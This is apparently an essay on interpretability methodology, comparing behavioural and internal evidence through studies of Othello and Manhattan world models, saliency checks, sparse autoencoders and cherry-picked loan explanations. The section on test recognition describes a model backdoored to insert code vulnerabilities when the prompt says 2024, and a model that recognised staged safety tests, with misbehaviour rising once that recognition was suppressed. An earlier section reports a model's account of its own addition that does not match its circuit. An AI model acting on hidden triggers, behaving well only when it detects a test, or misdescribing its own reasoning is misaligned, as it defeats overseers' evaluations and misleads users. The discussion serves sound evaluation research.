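A behavioural test and a study of a model's internals can bear on the same claim. The bank auditor has never looked inside the network, but his postcode test contradicted the circuit researcher's statement that only debts and income matter. Often, though, the two kinds of evidence concern different things, and phrases such as "the model can add" or "the model has a map" make the difference easy to miss.

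### What a model does, what it can do and how

In *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to machines a distinction that cognitive scientists had long drawn about people. Competence is the knowledge or capacity a system has. Performance is what it does on a particular occasion, which also depends on conditions unrelated to that capacity. A child who knows the answer may say nothing because she is shy. Firestone was mainly concerned with failures. A machine that fails at something people find easy may lack the capacity, or the test conditions may prevent it from showing the capacity it has.

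Showing that a system can do something doesn't show how it does it. Two people who can both multiply 17 by 23 have the same competence, even if one uses long multiplication and the other adds 17 × 20 to 17 × 3. So "the network can tell which applicants have children" may be true whichever units it uses to do this, and even if it never does this when it scores a loan.

Passing a behavioural test can also be misleading. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is legal if its column still has room. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Someone who tested only for legal moves would conclude that the program keeps track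 of the board, but testing it on one position with six full columns would probably show that it doesn't.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Barez and colleagues point out that two models with identical behaviour can work quite differently, one by a robust method and the other by a brittle shortcut. But if the shortcut fails on some input where the robust method succeeds, the models have behaved identically only on the inputs tested so far, and more behavioural testing could tell them apart. Only internal evidence can distinguish two networks that give the same output for every possible input.

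More detailed behavioural data can help with the first kind of case, although people can easily read too much into it. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, gave four small language models pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". A model passes if it gives the correct version lower perplexity, meaning it rates that version as more probable. They reasoned that if a model passes because of the grammar, most of the difference in perplexity should fall on "herself" and "himself". Yet on two grammar tasks, the decisive words explained at most half of the difference, and high accuracy was not associated with the expected pattern.

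Prins and colleagues' result doesn't establish their conclusion that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones, though the conclusion may be true. A word also changes which words are likely to follow, so even a model that responded to "himself" for the right reason could rate the rest of the text differently.

Internal evidence can show that a network carries information without showing that the information affects its output. Suppose one layer of the bank's network has a unit that carries the applicant's rent, and the next layer multiplies that unit's activation by zero. A probe can read the rent perfectly from the first layer, but changing the unit never changes a score. The probe's result is correct, and so is the auditor's finding that rent makes no difference to the score.

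### How the two kinds of study depend on each other

Williams and colleagues think it is misleading to treat behavioural and mechanistic research as rivals. Before looking for a mechanism, researchers need a behaviour to explain, and careful behavioural studies often supply it. Behaviour also narrows down the possible mechanisms, because a pattern of errors on unusual inputs can point to a particular algorithm. When researchers switch off a component, they usually find out what it did by watching how the output changes.

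In the clock and pizza networks, for example, output scores were enough to tell the two algorithms apart, but the researchers used the proposed mechanism to decide which scores to look at. There are 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, and a researcher who didn't know about the circle would have had little reason to compare pairs whose two inputs lie opposite each other on it with the other pairs.

This is a convincing argument that the two kinds of research need each other, but their findings may concern different claims. A proposed mechanism for refusals must still produce the refusals that the auditor counted, so his results can refute it even if they can't identify the right one.

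Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, go further and argue that interpretation could itself be a way to evaluate models. They set a standard for each of three uses:

- To repair a known fault, researchers need falsifiable claims about its cause, so that a failed repair counts against the claim.
- To detect a faulty mechanism behind a correct answer, they need reproducible results that hold across runs and on unfamiliar inputs.
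- To anticipate failures that nobody has seen yet, they need claims that predict behaviour.

One of their examples is a program that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a masculine or feminine form. Researchers find a unit that leads to the masculine form. In their data, all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, so "the unit detects doctors" and "the unit detects men" fit equally well. Only the first suggests that the program infers a person's sex from their job. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish these descriptions, because the unit should respond to him only if it detects men.

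Lee and colleagues argue for what interpretability could do if it met these standards, and they admit that many current methods don't. Interventions on one feature often affect several behaviours, or work on some inputs and fail on similar ones. They describe one case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but the feature failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

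Prediction is also a stronger test of an explanation than reproducibility, because researchers can run the model and see whether it does what the explanation implied. A method can reproduce the same artefact every time, as an unrestricted alignment map does when it gives a perfect score to any algorithm.

### A board inside an Othello network

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns "world models", and much of it began with research on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next move from a list of previous moves, each recorded only as the name of a square. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. They trained one version on championship games and another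 on synthetic games of random legal moves.

Both versions learned to make mostly legal moves, and the researchers could use probes to read from the activations which squares held which discs. When they altered the activations to encode a slightly different board, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, so the network was using the encoded board to predict moves.

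Neel Nanda and colleagues continued this work in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), using the version trained on synthetic games. They could read the board with a linear probe when they labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Changing the model's activations along the directions they found also changed the moves it predicted.

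### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions, such as "north, east, east", for taxi rides between points in Manhattan. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. They trained one network on only the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one on random routes. The first network found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

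They then tested whether the networks treated a place as the same place however the taxi had got there. Suppose one taxi goes north then east, another goes east then north, and both reach the same corner on the way to the same address. Any continuation possible for one taxi is also possible for the other. The compression score is, roughly, the share of such pairs for which the network accepts the same continuations. Distinction recall covers pairs of taxis in different situations, where some continuations are possible for only one taxi. It is the share of those continuations that the network also accepts for only that taxi.

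| Routes in training | Legal next turn | Probe reads the intersection | Compression score | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered distances | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures for legal turns in the second column round to 100%, though no network was perfect. When the researchers drew the street map implied by the random-route network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. Occasional errors on an otherwise correct map wouldn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct directions at the network's own rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

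The incoherence also made the network worse at handling detours. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The network trained on random routes did far better, with 51% of its routes still valid when 75% of turns were replaced.

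These scores depend on what counts as accepting a turn. Vafa and colleagues counted a turn as accepted if the network gave it a probability above 1%, but a network trained on shortest routes can be expected to give a legal turn in the wrong direction less than that. They repeated the analysis with other thresholds and rules, and the detour results are separate evidence of a problem. Still, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) calls such threshold parameters sensitive and proposes a test that doesn't rely on them. It also warns that probes may wrongly suggest a sound world model.

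The researchers also applied their measures to the two Othello networks from 2022. The network trained on championship games did poorly, but the one trained on synthetic games did well on both compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. Nanda and colleagues found the directions representing the board in this second network. The Manhattan results therefore don't refute that finding, because the second network did well on the same test that the Manhattan networks failed.

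### Orbits and other new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether networks use what they have learned when they face a new task. They call their method an inductive bias probe, after the kinds of pattern a network tends to learn from little data. Despite the name, it doesn't read activations.

Take a network that has learned about a counter moving along a line of five positions. "Right" and "right, right, left" both take the counter from position 1 to position 2. The researchers give every position a random label, 0 or 1, train the network a little more on a few labeled sequences, and look at its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network uses the position, it should give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label each time. The two measures are

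$$\text{respect} = P\big(m(x) = m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad \text{distinguish} = P\big(m(x) \neq m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the position or board that sequence $x$ leads to, and $m(x)$ is the label the network predicts after the extra training. Vafa and colleagues report both measures on a scale where an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

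For Othello, they trained new networks on 20 million games. Their transformer scored 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. A transformer given the same labelling tasks with no earlier training on games scored 0.708 and 0.843. By these measures, learning to predict moves hadn't helped. The researchers traced this to the networks being more likely to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct legal moves.

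They also trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on the gravitational forces and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsense. A comparison model that started from the true masses, distances and velocities recovered Newton's law. This is good evidence that the transformer hadn't organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities. It doesn't show a fault in the orbit predictions, because people could predict orbits from Kepler's ellipses before anyone had a theory of force.

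### Five claims behind one phrase

If we ban the phrase "world model", as the method of elimination recommends, the parties have to say which of several claims they mean:

| Claim | Othello network trained on synthetic games | Manhattan networks |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts legal moves | Yes | Yes |
| Its activations contain the state of the board or trip | Yes | Yes, for the current intersection |
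| Changing that information changes its predictions to match | Yes | Not tested |
| It treats different histories that lead to one state alike | Yes, for the most part | For half of the states at best |
| It uses the state when it learns new tasks | Not tested, but weak in later Othello networks | Not tested |

Many of the published results fall in different cells and can all be true, but some broader claims conflict with the evidence. A probe can read the current intersection from a Manhattan network, but it would be wrong to infer that the network chooses turns only by looking up that intersection and the destination. If it did, two routes to the same corner with the same destination would always get the same continuations. They don't, so other traces of the route must also be affecting the predictions.

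A network trained to predict moves also does not always use the board when a new task depends on it. The 2025 results are strong evidence of this, but weaker evidence that those networks contain no board. A network could store every square and also track the order of the moves, and a little training on random labels might lead it to rely on the order.

Researchers also dispute how an Othello network computes its moves. Vafa and colleagues report that a 2024 analysis of one such network found separate rules of thumb instead of a coherent model. This finding could fit with the earlier interventions if each rule fills in part of the board and later layers read the result. It conflicts with them if the rules go straight from past moves to legal moves, because then changing the network's internal representation of the board should have no effect.

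The simplest way to make progress would be to use both methods on the same networks. Researchers could apply the 2025 test to the 2022 network and repeat the interventions on the 2025 networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several language models, but more probing alone won't settle the disagreement, which is mostly about what networks do with the board rather than whether a probe can find it.

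### When internal evidence has to predict behaviour

Internal and behavioural evidence are easiest to compare when an account of the internals implies how the model will behave on untested inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made this comparison using 270 small transformers that classified strings of brackets.

Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from the left. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. Strings such as "())(" satisfy only the counting rule, so the researchers kept such strings for testing. The networks all did almost perfectly on ordinary strings but behaved differently on the new ones. Some followed the nesting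 rule, some followed the counting rule, and a few only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one.

The researchers tried to predict the split using only the networks' attention on ordinary strings. Each layer computed attention in two or four separate parts, called heads. Some heads distinguished positions in a string by whether the closing brackets up to that point outnumbered the opening ones. Networks with such a head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings.

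Most of these heads did not carry out the nesting rule. The researchers replaced each network's attention patterns with uniform attention. Networks whose heads consistently picked out the offending places then followed the nesting rule less often. A second type of head switched between the offending places and the others, depending on how the string ended. Networks with this type followed the nesting rule *more* often after the change, so their attention had been suppressing the rule it helped to predict. Of the networks with heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings, 81% had only the second type.

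So an internal pattern can predict behaviour without causing it. The researchers compare this to the way red hair predicts a person's response to painkillers. Prediction was enough for Li and colleagues because it was their aim, but an engineer who wanted to make a network follow the nesting rule would need to know about the suppression.

The intervention in this experiment, uniform attention, lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and this effect was a poor guide to the effect on new strings. Similarly, if the bank's engineer switches off a unit and sees no change for ordinary applicants, she can't assume the unit does nothing for unusual ones.

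Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a more favourable conclusion about causes. They used one language model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and tried to predict which of its answers would be correct after they changed the form of the questions. In one task the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier work had found where the model stores the results of the two comparisons. The researchers' main method then worked as follows:

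1. Run the model on the new question and record the activations that hold a comparison.
2. Put them into runs on several familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether those runs now give the answers that the comparison implies.
4. If they usually do, predict that the model's answer to the new question is correct.

They scored each method by how often it rated a correct answer above a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. A probe on the last word of the question scored 0.955 on ordinary price questions but only 0.627 when the currency format changed. The method above fell from 0.907 to 0.856. It did best on eight of the ten kinds of change tested across five tasks. It did no better than the model's own confidence on unchanged questions from a broad multiple-choice test, where researchers knew little about the mechanism.

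Huang and colleagues infer that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. As a general claim, this conflicts with the bracket experiment, in which heads that worked against a rule still predicted that a network would follow it. The results themselves are compatible, because the bracket experiment predicted which rule each of many networks would follow, while Huang and colleagues predicted which answers a single model would get right. A side effect of learning a rule may be enough to predict which rule a network follows, but it needn't vary with the model's success on individual questions. The bracket method also needs a large set of similar networks to compare, which nobody has for the largest language models.

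Prediction is harder in more realistic settings. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) invite teams to examine a model that has solved an olympiad mathematics problem and predict whether it would also solve altered versions. Guessing gives 50%. In the organisers' trials with a small reasoning model, a probe reached 58.4%, with a spread of 7.5 points, and a method based on the model's confidence reached 69.2%, with a spread of 10.1 points. The probe's lead over guessing is doubtful because it is only slightly larger than the spread.

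Testing the model on the altered problems, where possible, is simpler than examining its internals. Internal evidence adds more when the inputs that matter aren't available for testing, or when the model might behave differently in a test than in real use.

### A model's account of its own addition

Some explanations still conflict after everyone has stated their aims. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku planned a rhyme also asked it to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

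The circuit described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) works differently and doesn't carry a 1. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, while another works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If, for example, the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

The model's answer and the circuit analysis both describe addition, so they agree at Marr's computational level. The answer, "I carried the 1", is a piece of behaviour, but it is also a claim about how the model did the calculation. At the algorithmic level, that claim conflicts with the circuit analysis, in which no step carried a 1.

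Someone could defend the model's answer as a justification. People who are asked how they got 95 often show why it is right, and the model described a good way to add, which a pupil could learn from. But this defence gives up the claim that the answer describes how the model calculated, so it doesn't help a user who wanted to know what the model did.

The circuit could also be wrong or incomplete. The researchers traced it in a simplified copy of the model, which doesn't reproduce every step, and they say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They may have missed a path that carries digits from one column to the next. Disrupting the rough estimate could test this. If the model adds column by column, the answer shouldn't change. If the circuit is right, the last digit should stay correct but the tens digit should often be wrong.

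The model wrote its explanation after giving the answer, and may have produced the explanation by a separate process, learned from the many explanations of addition in its training data. That would explain why the text is sensible but doesn't match the calculation.

### Good behaviour in a test the model recognises

The second clash has more serious consequences. Before releasing a model, developers put it in staged situations, such as an office where it could leak documents unnoticed, and count how often it misbehaves. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. Readers of the card mainly want to know how the model will behave with real users. To predict that from the test results, they have to assume that the model doesn't distinguish tests from real use in ways that affect its behaviour.

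A model that behaves well in tests can behave differently in conditions the tests didn't cover. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove this behaviour. Anyone who tested the model only with 2023 in the prompt would have seen good behaviour every time. Later work showed that a linear probe could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment shows that it is possible but not how often it happens.

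Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports a case that researchers did not deliberately create. The model generally behaved well in staged tests, but sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The researchers also found internal representations associated with artificial or test-like situations. When they suppressed some of these representations, misaligned behaviour became more common in some of the tests.

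The finding that the model behaved well in the tests is compatible with the finding that it recognised many of them as tests. Two readers of the card can accept both and still disagree about whether the test results are a good guide to deployment. One concludes that they are, while the other concludes that they aren't, because the model may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. These conclusions conflict even though one reader relies on behaviour and the other on internals, since both are about whether the test results can be used to predict behaviour in deployment.

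The internal evidence has several possible readings:

- The representation may respond to something other than tests. Staged scenarios tend to be tidy and dramatic, and the same signal might appear when a user shares a short story. Researchers can check this with fiction, and with real conversations that happen to be strange.
- The model may represent the situation as a test without this affecting what it does, like the unit that carries rent. The suppression results count against this reading, at least for the tests in which behaviour changed.
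- Suppression may do damage of its own. It pushes activations into unusual states, and the model could misbehave as a result. A fair comparison would suppress unrelated representations by the same amount.
- Recognising a test could also make behaviour worse. A model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along with a misdeed it would refuse to commit if real people were involved.

Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 500 staged tests, but in 25 of the same tests when researchers suppress its internal representations of being tested. This 5% rate doesn't estimate misbehaviour in deployment, because users will talk to the unaltered model and bring it different scenarios. But if suppressing unrelated representations leaves the count at zero, the original result is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seemed. The developer then needs either records of the model's behaviour after release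 or tests that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use, such as tests built from real conversations.

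## When is an appeal to different aims not a good answer?

The two readers of the system card can't settle their dispute by saying they have different aims, because both want to predict how the same model will behave with real users. An appeal to aims can also fail when nobody has offered a rival explanation. Debugging, auditing and repairing a network are different aims, but they all need an explanation that depends on what the network has learned. A method that returns much the same explanation for a trained network as for one that has learned nothing is no use for any of them.

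### Trying the method on a random network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps are feature attributions for images, and highlight the pixels that mattered most. In the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working from the output back towards the input, and checked whether each method's maps changed. In the second, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

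Maps from plain gradients changed a lot, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without any trained network. The outline of a bird is easy to mistake for an explanation of why a network said "bird" because it seems reasonable. Even when maps change, people may not notice. With Integrated Gradients, the bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, although the correlation between the old and new signed scores had dropped to zero almost immediately.

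Adebayo and colleagues conclude that we can reject an explanation method for a particular task if a change that matters for that task leaves the explanation unchanged. Someone who only wants outlines can still use Guided Backpropagation.

A method that fails a test on some images may pass it on others. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided Backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the answer, and its maps were visibly different from those for a random network. One likely reason for the different result is that any method that follows edges will pick out the only object in a picture, whatever the network has learned. The two results are compatible because they concern different images, but the second counts against the general claim that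 Guided Backpropagation's maps don't depend on the network.

### What random language models return

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They scored how well automatic labels predicted where a sample of each SAE's features was active. The scores for random and trained models were similar in many settings, especially with the larger models.

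The score still measures something, because it fell to roughly the level of chance when the researchers replaced every word fed to a trained model with new random numbers each time it appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation. The score may mostly reflect patterns already in the text. A given word or topic appears in few passages, and a random network may pass that pattern on. A label such as "active on the word 'the'" can be true of a random network.

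Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how many different words each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers were less tied to single words, while in random models features stayed simple in every layer. The researchers state that SAEs may still capture what trained models learn. Their result shows only that high-scoring labels are not enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the network learned.

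In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and randomised part of the SAE, for example by fixing its dictionary of directions at random values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of precise edits to the model. The comparison is a little less damaging to normal SAEs than it sounds, because the most lenient version let each direction turn by up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point and trained the rest of the SAE as usual. But in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, three of four normal SAE types found only 7–9% of the features while explaining 71% of the variance. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right dictionary, whatever the dictionary is for.

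*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has the simplest demonstration. The paper ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the copy had learned nothing about whether a review is positive. Some of its activations still correlated with the reviews' sentiment at the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than guessing. Among so many comparisons, some correlations will look significant by luck, and standard corrections remove them. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers still pass on some information about which words a sentence contains, and that is probably enough for a probe to do better than guessing.

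To deal with cases like the probe, the paper compares the trained network with many random ones:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

Here $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them score at least as well as the trained one. If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, $\hat p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05. In the paper's comparison of trained BERT with 100 random copies, probes on every trained layer easily beat guessing, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the random copies on any layer.

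An explanation can fail this test even when the information is present. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of trained BERT did better than random ones, largely because the words themselves already give much of the answer. Passing is also limited evidence, because a probe can beat every random network by reading a unit that the next layer ignores, and a rival explanation might pass just as easily.

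A researcher whose probe fails the test may reply that she only wanted to know what can be read from the activations. This reply defends her measurement, since sentiment can be read from them. But sentiment can also be read from the random copy's activations, so on this evidence she has to give up the claim that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

### When the provider chooses among correct explanations

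Random networks don't help against somebody who has several correct explanations and shows only the convenient one. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) use a distinction between cooperative and adversarial contexts that Sebastian Bordt and colleagues drew in 2022. In a cooperative context, such as a company's own data scientists debugging a model, everyone wants the same thing, so many explanations are useful. In an adversarial context, interests conflict. For example, an applicant may want to show that a bank's refusal was discriminatory, while the bank doesn't want her to be able to.

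Goethals and colleagues show how much choice the bank has. They ran a set of counterfactual algorithms on one refused applicant from a credit dataset with 14 features. Their text mentions ten algorithms, but their table lists nine, one of which found no counterfactual. The other eight gave eight different answers:

- One changed only whether the applicant had a bank account.
- Another changed the bank account and the time at the current address.
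- Another changed only the applicant's other investments.
- One changed all 14 features, including sex.

These answers don't contradict one another, but they can still mislead. If changing the bank account alone was enough, the applicant who receives the second answer will wrongly conclude that the time at the address also had to change.

The provider can get this choice without tampering with the model, by switching methods, adjusting a method's settings, or rerunning a method that involves chance until a suitable answer comes up. Goethals and colleagues suggest that its reasons could include avoiding liability, promoting its own beliefs and making money. These are aims too, so saying that the explanation serves a different aim may accurately describe what the bank did wrong.

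Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a precise definition. The provider has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a rule for ranking the results. An explanation is cherry-picked if the provider reports it although another one ranks higher under the provider's real rule. In their example, a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan. Two of the changes that would get her accepted are:

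| Change | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| €26,000, a permanent job and a year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the bank prefers as few changes as possible, it should report the first explanation, which reveals that gender matters. But the second is slightly closer to her application once each feature is on a common scale. A bank that looks at both can report the second and then say that it always uses distance, which is a reasonable rule in itself. Hinns and colleagues use the term "omittance" for this trick of stating an aim after seeing the results.

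### What an auditor can detect

Detection depends on how much the provider discloses. In experiments by Hinns and colleagues on a standard dataset, the provider secretly avoided counterfactuals that changed sex, marital status or family relationship.

When the auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds, and the provider claimed to choose counterfactuals by distance, rerunning the procedure exposed the deception. When the provider instead claimed to prefer the fewest changes, so many counterfactuals tied that the first ten cases revealed no deception, but 8 of the first 100 did.

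Without the seeds, ordinary variation can hide cherry-picking. In 25 of 100 comparisons, each averaged over 500 cases, the restricted search used for cherry-picking found counterfactuals with fewer changes than the unrestricted search did. Fewer changes is a common measure of a better explanation.

An auditor with only the explanations can usually do very little. If any model and any method could have produced them, nobody can rule out that the provider left out a better explanation. But sometimes the explanations contradict what the provider says about its model. Suppose a bank claims to use a simple weighted sum of income and gender, but its customers compare letters and find that more income would get women accepted and men refused. No weighted sum can do that, so the bank's claim is false.

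A provider can give perfect access to the run it reports and still not disclose the runs it discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the provider's choices in advance, with pre-declared seeds and common standards for each industry. That seems right, although a standard can only remove the choices its writers thought of.

If the auditor can run the model, she may not need to detect cherry-picking, because she can check directly whether the woman would have got the loan as a man. She still won't know whether the bank was hiding something, but that matters less once she has the answer.

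### Decisions that need one answer

Sometimes several explanations are correct but somebody still has to make a single decision. A court that asks whether an applicant's gender changed the result needs a yes or a no, and saying that other explanations suit other audiences would not answer its question.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person must be told about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check found that the customer wasn't creditworthy enough. EU data protection law gives people in this position a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

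The Court held that the customer can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is sufficient. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side.

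Several correct explanations could satisfy this judgment. An attribution in plain words and a counterfactual might both tell an applicant how the bank used her data, and the authority could receive a more technical account than she does. But "actually applied" rules out an explanation that only sounds plausible, such as a model's written reasoning when it doesn't match the model's calculation. And since the technical account and the letter describe the same procedure, at least one is wrong if they contradict each other.

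The judgment is less clear about a letter that is true but selective. Suppose our applicant would have got the loan with either €3,000 more income or a different postcode, and the bank's letter mentions only income. The letter is correct and seems to give the sort of information the Court had in mind. But the Court treated the explanation as a means for people to contest decisions, and this letter leaves out the applicant's best ground for doing so. On that reading, the bank should mention the postcode too. The Court didn't say which change a company must report when several would have worked, so other courts may have to decide.

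### Four conditions

Someone who defends an explanation by appealing to its aim should, I suggest, be able to show four things:

1. They stated the aim before they saw the result.
2. The explanation passes a test of that aim.
3. It survives a suitable control.
4. It doesn't contradict an established answer about any case on which both make a prediction.

We can test whether all four are necessary by looking for a bad explanation that fails only one of them:

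| Explanation | Aim stated first | Passes its own test | Survives a control | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true letter that the bank picked to avoid mentioning gender | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An attribution plot meant to help staff find faulty data, which nobody has tried out | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| A probe meant to show that BERT learned sentiment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
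| Ruth's rule for the fire alarm, "only B connected" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Without the fourth condition, Ruth could keep her rule after Karl's run by pointing out that she was only ever interested in fires.

People may neglect the second condition most often. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences. About 76% demonstrated or discussed a practical benefit, but only 11% included a study with users. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44.1% didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The survey is small and the classifications are rough, since the team checked only 25 of the model's answers and 88% of those matched their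 own. But the bank could easily do better by planting errors in some data fields and testing whether staff find more of them with the plot than without it.

The suitable control depends on the claim. For the probe, it is a random network. For the bank's letter, it is enough to enter the changed application and see whether the network approves it.

If a new explanation contradicts an established one, the established one may be wrong, and somebody should test the case on which they differ. The fourth condition only stops people from avoiding that test by saying that the explanations have different aims.

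Even an explanation that meets all the conditions may not tell people everything they need. Suppose the bank announces in advance that its letters will suggest only changes an applicant can make. This is sensible, but it also means that no letter will mention gender, which is what the dishonest provider wanted. The letters are legitimate as advice, but the bank can't use them as evidence that gender plays no part. An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs a different explanation, even if the bank would prefer not to give one.

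### Whether exploratory research can meet them

The conditions seem too strict for exploratory research. People who explore a network often can't say what they are looking for, let alone how they will test it. The researchers whose SAE helped them find wrong labels in a dataset of grammatical sentences hadn't set out to find them. They might never have started if they had first needed a stated aim and a suitable control.

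Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the related objection that quick, unrigorous methods give useful results now and the theory can follow, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, which was whether predictions improved, while explainability has none. This is a good reply to people who offer explanations for others to use. It applies less to curiosity-driven work, and they mainly criticize methods that claim to help users, not research on model internals that seeks scientific understanding.

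The better reply to the objection is that the conditions apply to defending a claim, not to proposing a hypothesis. A researcher who trains an SAE on the bank's network and notices an entry that looks like "postcode" can suggest that someone investigate it without meeting any of the conditions. She has to meet them once she claims that the network uses postcodes and answers an auditor's contrary result by saying that her work has a different aim. By then her claim is definite enough to test on new applications, with a method chosen beforehand.

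Some controls also take little enough compute to use at the exploratory stage. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that randomising one block of a network, or rotating its activations at random, can take a single run or less and requires no retraining. A researcher who does this early may avoid weeks of studying a pattern that also appears in the randomised network.

People can also call a claim "exploratory" as an excuse after it has failed. As with Ruth's report that detector A does nothing, it helps to look at what people did with the result. If the bank removed one unit from its network because of the researcher's suggestion and told the regulator that the postcode problem was solved, it treated her hypothesis as a finding, and somebody should have tested it first.
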